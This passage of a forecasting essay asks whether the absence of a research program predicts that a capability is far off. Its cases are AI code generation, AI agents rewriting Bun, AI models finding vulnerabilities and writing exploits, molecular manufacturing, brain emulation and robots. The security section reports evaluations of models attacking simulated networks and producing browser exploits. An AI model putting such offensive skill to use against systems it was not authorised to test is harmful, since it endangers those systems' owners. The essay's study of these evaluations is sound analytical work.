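A Codex model with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J, which was twenty times as large. GPT-J, however, easily beat Tabnine, a commercial product made specifically for completing code. The comparison is a little unfair because Tabnine was mainly meant to finish a line that a programmer had started, but it again shows a general model outperforming a specialized one.

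Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with GPT-3's knowledge of English, but models trained from scratch on code alone ended up just as good, though they took longer to train. So GPT-3 mainly contributed a method and evidence that it would work on code. Someone could in principle have trained Codex without GPT-3, but OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3's unexpected ability to program as a reason for trying.

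### A gap of about a year

The published gap between the by-product and the dedicated program was about fourteen months, from the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to the Codex paper in July 2021. The gap inside OpenAI was probably much shorter, because Chen and colleagues collected the training code for Codex in the same month that the GPT-3 paper appeared. Collecting data does not prove that a full project had begun, but downloading 54 million code projects suggests that they already had a use in mind.

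Suppose a forecaster had searched the literature in the autumn of 2020 for work on systems that write ordinary code from a description. The forecaster would have found decades of program synthesis research, some smaller language models adapted to code, and autocomplete products such as Tabnine, none of which looked close to writing whole functions reliably. Testing GPT-3 might not have helped either, since a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as the full GPT-3, solved none of Chen and colleagues' problems. The forecaster could reasonably have concluded that nobody was seriously working on the capability and that it was several years away, but would have been proved wrong within a year.

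The argument assumes that a capability comes only from work aimed at it, and that such work would be publicly known. Both assumptions failed for code generation. GPT-3's crude ability to write programs came from work with other aims, and deliberate work on code generation then went on for months before its results were published. The first failure alone would have weakened the argument only somewhat, because GPT-3's programs were too poor to be much use, and turning that ability into a product took deliberate effort, as did turning fission into a reactor.

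The base rate depends on what an outsider could have found in the summer of 2016, five years before Codex. Work on program synthesis was easy to find, and Balog and colleagues cite a paper from that year on generating code from English text. The argument from absence would therefore not have applied to "computers that write programs", though an outsider would have found almost nothing on "language models that write ordinary Python".

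### Rewriting software in 2026

Five years after Codex wrote single functions, AI agents were rewriting entire programs. The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, whose creator, Jarred Sumner, described the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in managing it kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, can rule out many of those mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust would take a small team a full year, during which users would see no improvement. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, as he disclosed at the top of the post.

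Asking a model to rewrite the program without mistakes would not have worked. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust, and had agents work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a copy of the code kept undoing one another's changes. Sumner then divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each, and barred commands that affected more than one file.

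At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for reasons it might fail, seeing only the changes and not the first agent's reasoning. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another component, but Rust automatically freed the memory while the component still needed it. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the error. None of the translation worked when it was first finished. Further rounds of agents fixed the compilation errors, then got individual commands to run, and then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the old one.

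*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026), a blog post about the project, calls it a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. It reports that the new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests when Sumner merged it in May, but contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections in which Rust relaxes its memory checks. That is a real shortcoming, since better memory safety was the reason for the change. Sumner had deliberately chosen a close translation, planning to remove unsafe code gradually later. By July the Rust version was already in wide use. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it, along with the names of 563 Rust files.

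Translation suits AI agents unusually well because the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, and a large test suite checks the result. Sumner had the equivalent of a million examples, compared with DeepCoder's five, plus a complete solution in another language. Writing a new program gives agents less guidance, but OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that began with an empty repository. Over five months, three engineers directed agents that produced about a million lines of code, including the tests' supporting tools and the documentation. The engineers merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, or about 3.5 per engineer per day.

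### What researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers provide forecasts to compare with these dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported a 2016 survey that asked when AI, given only a specification and several examples, would be able to write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The survey asked when a leading laboratory could achieve this within a year if it chose to, which should give an earlier date than asking when someone would actually do it.

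The combined forecast from 36 respondents gave even odds after 8.2 years, or in 2024. Some accounts give 2026 because *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers from 17 respondents, with a median of ten years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander judged that AI reached the milestone in 2021, the year Codex was released.

That is three to five years early, but the forecast was not terrible. The typical respondent also gave a 10% chance of success within three years and a 90% chance within twenty, which implies a roughly 20% chance within five years. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) found the survey fairly accurate overall, with coding and text generation arriving faster than expected and robotics and game playing more slowly.

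The same researchers expected a neural network that learns to sort long lists of numbers after 6.2 years, and one that writes the code for sorting two years later. By Alexander's reckoning, the milestones came in the opposite order, with code-writing in 2021 and sorting in 2022. In 2016 people were visibly working on the sorting task, and the survey question named three recent systems that attempted it. The difference is small and the dates are partly a matter of judgment, but the reversal fits the idea that experts expect progress where they can see people working.

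By the next survey, AI could already write simple Python code, which makes the forecast harder to excuse. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected 738 responses between June and August 2022, about a year after the Codex paper. According to Alexander, respondents expected this capability in 2025, so the forecast had moved only one year closer in six years.

Some respondents may have interpreted "concise, efficient, human-readable" code as a higher standard than Codex met. Others may have assumed that the survey covered only things AI could not yet do. Alexander found that this second explanation could not account for everything, because the same respondents also predicted that AI would need four to ten years to do five tasks that ChatGPT could do three months later. Many respondents probably worked on other subjects and had never tried a code-writing model.

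*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), based on an October 2023 survey, reported even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments from a set of specifications, with no further human help. Respondents expected it to take 12 years before AI could replicate a published machine-learning study and 19 before it could carry out and write up a good one. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated, they most often chose one in the category "Computer and Mathematical".

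| Survey | Milestone | Even odds by | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Simple Python code | 2024 or 2026 | 2021 |
| 2022 | Simple Python code | 2025 | 2021 |
| 2023 | Website that handles payments | 2028 | By 2026 |

The last date is an inference from the larger projects. Engineers supervised both the Bun translation and OpenAI's project, so neither meets the survey's condition of no further human help. But a payment site is a much smaller job, and agents that can produce a million lines of working software under light supervision should be able to build one alone.

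In 2020 a forecaster could have blamed a late forecast on the lack of any visible program. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 no longer had that excuse, because OpenAI had published its method and its scores, which rose steadily with the size of the model, and GitHub was selling the product to programmers. The argument from absence misled people about coding for roughly a year, but forecasts still put progress too late for at least two more years, when companies were openly working on it. Finding the research program would have corrected the first mistake, but correcting the second required a good estimate of how fast the program was moving, which most of the people surveyed evidently lacked.

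## Finding software vulnerabilities

A model that can write and repair programs can also find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. It can sometimes also write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws, for instance to take control of a computer. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills, since many flaws are hard to turn into anything harmful. AI companies sold their coding models as tools for programmers, so a forecaster who relied on stated aims would have had little reason to expect a model that was good at breaking into computers.

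### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public, largely because of its security skills. It gave access only to selected organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

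Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this. They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said the improvements that made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

The change was largest in exploit development. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 other attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a more formal version of the test, in which nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, so the count overstates the variety of what the model could do. Mythos Preview still beat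 the earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws.

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but a reader who expected the same of the next model would soon have been wrong. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, so outsiders were reading about a weaker model than the one the company already had.

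The evidence of improvement is clearer for developing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to finding vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

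### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the security skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges AISI rates as expert-level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

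Each challenge tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

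AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. A small improvement in ability could explain the rise from three to six completions on the first network. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Some of the difference may also be chance, since each version made only ten attempts.

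The average number of steps completed was a better early indicator than the number of completed attacks. A forecaster who counted only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, similar to its near-zero result in the Firefox experiment, even though it typically got halfway. Partial credit had the same advantage in scoring GPT-3's arithmetic, and in this case someone had thought to measure the ability in advance.

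AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend.

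The institute found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes about five doublings, or roughly two years at the faster rate. Yet Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its day, but these caveats are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Anyone who followed the scores would have expected models to become good at this, though not so soon, and would have had much more warning than someone who relied on the developers' descriptions of their products.

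### Testing the by-product claim

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account directly. The Anthropic system card describes the training data as a mix of public web text, other datasets and model-generated text, which neither confirms nor rules out that the data included security exercises.

Some indirect evidence supports the company. METR, a research non-profit, tracks the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to the 4.7 months for security tasks. We would expect similar rates if the same improvements drove both, although separate efforts with growing budgets could also produce them. In June 2025, Anthropic had also reported that language models without any special security training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers if researchers gave them suitable tools.

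Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, came closer to running an experiment. Its Kimi models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the company cannot recall them afterwards. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. It also trained a version without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of both versions, and of the earlier Kimi K3, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

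| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro make the more useful comparison, because the removal is the only difference between them that Moonshot has described. It lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Scores near 100% have little room to move, so the effect is easier to see in the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The removed material clearly helped, but the model still solved four in five tasks without it, so most of the skill must have come from somewhere else.

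The released model, K3.1 Pro, scored almost 48 points higher than K3 even after the removal, but that gap reflects everything that changed between the two models, not just the by-product. K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for success, across hundreds of subject areas. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave no details of any changes to the architecture, the data or the amount of computation, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the gap each change caused.

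The 81% also does not show how a model would perform if it had never seen security material. According to Maier, Moonshot removed such material from two later stages of training. But the model shares its base with K3, whose pre-training text presumably included a good deal of writing about security. Ordinary code collections also contain many fixed vulnerabilities, with notes explaining the fixes.

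Maier also reports that Moonshot attributed the skill's growth partly to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, yet writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This may fairly describe the company's intentions, but a model that practices security tasks is learning them directly, even if they make up a small part of its training and the company included them for another reason.

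General ability does not fully predict security skill, either. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. On the 32-step network, however, it averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Those figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. One hypothesis, in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that the gap comes from distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs and might pass on some abilities better than others.

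Coding and security skills seem to be separable, since Anthropic separated them on purpose in Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the company tried to reduce some of the model's security skills during training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* put the model's general abilities ahead of Opus 4.6's and its security abilities at about the same level.

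The by-product claim is therefore partly right. General coding ability seems to supply most of what a model needs to find and exploit flaws, and security material adds to it. A developer can limit the skill to some extent, but only through deliberate effort. This reverses the usual forecasting assumption that a capability won't appear until someone works to produce it.

### The programs that did exist

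Security researchers were automating the search for vulnerabilities long before language models could help, so Anthropic's statement does not mean that nobody was working on it. They used fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and check for crashes. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* describes the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in which teams used language models to examine millions of lines of code for flaws to repair.

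Google also had a program, called Big Sleep. The founder of a code-security company, commenting online on *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders*, said that Google announced Big Sleep in November 2024 and that it had found about 20 vulnerabilities. The same commenter dated OpenAI's equivalent, Aardvark, to October 2025.

The results were also public. The IAPS policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and that reported totals stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. In February 2026, two months before the Mythos Preview announcement, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities with little or no prompting.

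Anthropic had people working on the problem. In an article about Sonnet 4.5, it called its models' earlier security skills "byproducts" of building useful assistants, but said it had assigned a small research team to make the new model better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. This need not contradict the later "did not explicitly train" statement about Mythos Preview. The team may not have helped train that model, or Carlini and colleagues may have meant that nobody trained it to write exploits. But a model that practices finding flaws to repair them is also learning the first half of an attack, so the statement is narrower than it may sound.

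A forecaster who searched for research programs in April 2025 would thus have found several, so the argument from absence would not have applied. A search in April 2021, five years before Mythos Preview, would have found plenty of work on fuzzers but almost nothing on language models that write exploits. As with code generation, whether the argument applies depends on how narrowly the forecaster defines the capability.

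### "No one would build that"

A harmful ability doesn't need its own research program when it rests on the same skills as something people want. In one version of the argument from absence, some people reason that no respectable company would set out to build a machine that breaks into computers, so such a machine is not coming soon. The premise may be true of most companies, but the conclusion follows only if the ability needs its own research program.

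Software security is close to an extreme case of this. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and whoever can find it can also attack it. Even writing exploits helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI partly credits Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits for its low rate of false alarms, which saves its users a lot of checking. A company that wanted only to build the best tool for defenders would still have reason to give it most of the skills an attacker needs.

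The appeal to motives also weakens the evidence it relies on, as Larson's complaint about commercial incentives did. If companies would be unlikely to build a harmful ability openly, seeing no one build it is only weak evidence that it is far off. Suppose they avoid visible programs so consistently that the probability of finding none is 0.95 if the ability is near and 0.98 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.97, so finding no program lowers the probability that the ability is near only from 10% to 9.7%.

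The fact that nobody is trying to build a harmful capability is better evidence that it is far off when the capability has little in common with anything useful. A company can improve its tractors for years without getting closer to making a land mine. So before relying on this evidence, a forecaster should list the skills the capability requires and check how many of them developers are already working to improve. For exploiting software, the list would have included reading unfamiliar code, forming a hypothesis about where it fails, running tests and persisting through many failed attempts, all of which a good programmer also needs to fix ordinary bugs.

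Restraint by one developer also has limited effect if others are close behind. AISI estimated that a leading open-weight model trailed the frontier in security skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. By the time of the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, four publicly released models had completed the 32-step network that only Mythos Preview could complete in April. Constantin reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, nearly five points above the model whose skills Moonshot had deliberately reduced.

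## Cases where nobody was working on it and it did not arrive

Few people record the neglected capabilities that never arrived, so a forecaster who learns from famous surprises, such as the nuclear reactor and GPT-3, will greatly overestimate how often the argument from absence fails.

Some invented numbers show how large this distortion can be. Suppose that 1,100 capabilities are missing today and that 1,000 of them have no research program. Ten years later, the count is as follows:

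| At the start | Arrived within ten years | Did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Program | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Someone who said that each of the 1,000 neglected capabilities was more than ten years away would have been right 99% of the time. Yet 10 of the 30 capabilities that did arrive had no program at the start. The argument would therefore look unreliable to someone who studied only the arrivals, even though nearly all the forecasts based on it were correct.

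The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who ignored research programs and predicted "not within ten years" for all 1,100 would have been right 97% of the time. Finding no program lowers the chance of arrival from 2.7% to 1%. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian calculation, the probability of finding no program is 0.33 if the capability is near and 0.93 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.36.

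The argument's measured accuracy also depends on which capabilities are on the list. Adding 9,000 that nobody wants would raise the accuracy to 99.9%, but we would learn nothing from the increase. A fair test needs capabilities that people described in detail and had strong reasons to want, such as molecular manufacturing and whole-brain emulation.

### Molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build products by moving reactive molecules into chosen positions. Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for this idea, but other scientists soon used it so broadly that he renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". By 1992 he was proposing desktop factories in which conveyors and positioning devices would join small parts into larger ones.

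The plan required mechanosynthesis, a kind of chemistry in which a machine brings the reacting molecules together instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. It also required enormous numbers of machines, so the factories had to be able to build more factories. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, and Drexler expected each machine to perform about a million steps per second. If each step added two atoms, one machine would need about 800 million years to build a gram, and finishing within an hour would take about seven trillion machines.

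They also had to make very few mistakes. If each step failed one time in a thousand and nothing corrected the errors, a product with a thousand parts would come out perfect 37% of the time, and one with ten thousand parts about once in 22,000 attempts.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that assemblers, like enzymes, do not need fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, where they cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would take the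 place of the liquid. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular manufacturing, also wrote that it "cannot be achieved by a collection of uncoordinated science projects", because somebody has to design the parts to work together. The argument from absence rests on the assumption that a capability arrives only through work aimed at it, and Drexler agreed in the case of molecular manufacturing.

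An outsider who counted programs by name would have gone badly wrong. Governments were funding something called nanotechnology, and The New Atlantis argued that American politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while industry had more modest products in mind. In 2003 Congress ordered a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly" rather than molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes an industry representative's explanation that scientists had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". (Drexler co-founded the institute.)

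The National Research Council's expert committee considered Drexler's proposal anyway in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It accepted that his arguments drew on established science, but wrote that building such structures would take "tools that do not yet exist" and that the arguments did not amount to a research plan. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and error rates that such systems would reach, and advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was an unusually careful "nobody knows how" claim, because the committee did not turn it into a date. It gave a date only for ordinary chipmaking, which would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if manufacturers kept halving their smallest features every five years.

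Some public work followed, including a project on three-dimensional mechanosynthesis that the US Department of Energy promoted, but a private company made the most sustained effort. Nanofactory Corporation was already at work in 2008, with two of the field's best-known advocates, according to a scientist's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory in 2017 and renamed it CBN Nano Technologies. For years its researchers filed patent applications instead of publishing papers, the same scientist explained in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), which announced their first experimental preprint.

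A forecaster who read only journals would have missed a research program that lasted at least 17 years before its first experimental paper. The forecast that molecular manufacturing was far off was still correct, even though it wrongly assumed that outsiders would see any work under way.

The company reported its main results in 2026. A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp probe over a surface to image it. CBN's researchers reversed this, fixing molecular tools to the surface and using the probe to carry the workpiece to them. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication*, a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, describes adding and removing single silicon atoms and pairs of carbon atoms at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. After aiming, the researchers only had to move the workpiece straight toward a tool and away again. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*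 (2026) reports that even this simple motion produced arrangements of carbon and silicon that nobody had described before.

Smalley denied that simple mechanical motion could produce precise chemistry, and these experiments are evidence against that claim. His other prediction, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, has held up better so far. The researchers call manufactured products "eventual". Forty years after Drexler's book, they can place two carbon atoms at a time, so a gram of carbon would take 25 sextillion steps.

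### Did neglect cause the absence?

In 2003 Drexler blamed slow American progress in molecular manufacturing on the "dangerous illusion that it is infeasible". If he was right, the argument from absence gave a good forecast, but the technology's difficulty had little to do with it. People didn't fund the work because they expected it to fail, and so the technology didn't arrive. Such a forecast holds only while the neglect lasts, and a single rich backer could make it wrong.

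CBN's history suggests that difficulty mattered more. The company's researchers wanted exactly this capability, and two of their co-authors, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, had contributed to more than two decades of theory on such tools, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. The company still took about 18 years to reach its first demonstrations, and the team had grown large by then. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, 2026) has 46 co-authors.

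A much larger program might have halved that time and been able to move a few atoms by 2017, which is still a long way from a factory. Neglect may have delayed the field by a decade or so, but this is a guess, since nobody has tried with a large budget.

Researchers elsewhere are now working on some of the same skills for other reasons. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules.

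### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a software model that reproduces its internal processes and so behaves as the original would. After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) listed 20 capabilities, grouped under scanning the brain, translating the images into a model, and running the simulation.

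The workshop's consensus was that a scan would have to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. The State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) lists a fruit fly's brain at 0.04 cubic millimeters and a mouse's at about 440. A scan at that resolution would produce 32 trillion blocks for the fly and about 350 quadrillion for the mouse.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked who would develop each capability if nobody cared about brain emulation. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field's progress, which makes it possible to check the answers:

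| Who had a reason to develop it | Examples | Progress since 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass markets | Processors, memory, virtual environments | Simulations near human-brain scale, with simplified neurons |
| Researchers with other aims | Microscopy, image processing | Complete wiring maps of adult fly brains |
| Almost nobody else | Working out from images how each cell and synapse behaves | Unsolved |

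Sandberg and Bostrom rightly considered the capabilities in the bottom row the hardest to forecast, because these had "weak drivers and a small number of researchers". The computing power came without any help from people interested in emulation. AI image analysis also helped lower the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

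At $100 per neuron, a map of a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. That matches the low end of the $7–21 billion that the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated in 2023 for human proofreading alone, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. At the same rate, a map of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost of a human map to $86 billion.

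However, even a perfect wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain, because it doesn't show how strong each connection is. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and two other neurons connect to it. If each connection contributes 6, the neuron fires only when both of the others are active. If each contributes 10, either is enough. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to infer such properties from images that show the molecules in each synapse as well as its shape. The training data would have to come from stimulating living tissue, recording the response, and then imaging the same tissue in molecular detail, across hundreds of types of synapse. Kording and colleagues compare their plan to AlphaFold, which learned from a large shared collection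 of protein structures. They write that neuroscience has no such dataset on the scale required, and argue that assembling one does not suit the incentives of individual laboratories.

Methods for recording brain activity are also improving much more slowly than imaging. The amount of data from electrical recordings doubles about every seven years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in *C. elegans*, a worm with only about 300 neurons.

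The most striking result so far is a simulated fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a virtual body, and the fly walked and groomed itself. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* took an earlier simulation, which had no body, as evidence that the wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does. If that also holds for larger brains, Kording and colleagues may be asking for more data than an emulation needs. But Eon's fly cannot form memories, so it does not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's milestone for an insect, which was an emulation that can learn.

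Brain emulation has received little effort rather than none. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. Eon Systems openly aims to emulate a human brain. The non-profit Carboncopies helps promote a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported plans to collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, and noted doubts about whether this was feasible.

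A forecaster who saw how little work was under way in 2008 and predicted no human emulation within 18 years would have been right. Neglect probably explains more of the delay here than for molecular manufacturing. Kording and colleagues describe the bottleneck as "shared calibration data, not ideas", and funding produces data more reliably than ideas.

### Household robots

If neglect were the main reason capabilities fail to arrive, capabilities pursued by many well-funded programs should arrive quickly. Robots that can do ordinary housework with their hands are a useful comparison, because companies have been openly spending a great deal of money to develop them.

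The roboticist Rodney Brooks began building humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992 and later founded a company that sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which restates forecasts from March 2025, he wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated and defended the forecast. He argued that robot companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He was less sure of a third argument, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether. He wrote that the companies' videos mostly showed slow pinching grasps, and that a person controlled the robot remotely whenever it handled objects in front of an audience. None of the videos showed a robot picking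 up something it could not see, or handling several small objects in one hand, as people do all the time. Brooks also reproduced a slide from his 1998 talks, with much the same sales pitch that companies use today.

Some of the companies' leaders largely agree. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which several of them called humanoid robots overhyped, although investors were putting billions of dollars into the industry. Respondents to the 2016 survey on AI progress had also been too optimistic about robotics.

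Brooks's forecast will be hard to score, because "pathetic" is not a measurement and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. His two examples, grasping unseen objects and handling several objects at once, would make a clearer test. His evidence describes the end of 2025, and some of it may be out of date long before 2036.

More than thirty years have passed since Brooks began his first humanoid, and many programs have ended without producing a general household robot. We therefore can't infer much from a visible program about how soon a capability will arrive. In the invented numbers above, a program raises the chance of arrival twentyfold, but 80 of the 100 capabilities with a program still do not arrive within ten years.

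### Parts that nobody else was making

These three capabilities needed equipment or measurements that no other field was producing. Chemists had no other use for molecules that transfer two carbon atoms on contact. Neuroscientists had reasons to map neural wiring and to record neural activity, but few had reason to do both in the same tissue, at scale and in molecular detail. Robot developers have plenty of video of people using their hands, but video doesn't record what the fingers feel or how hard they press.

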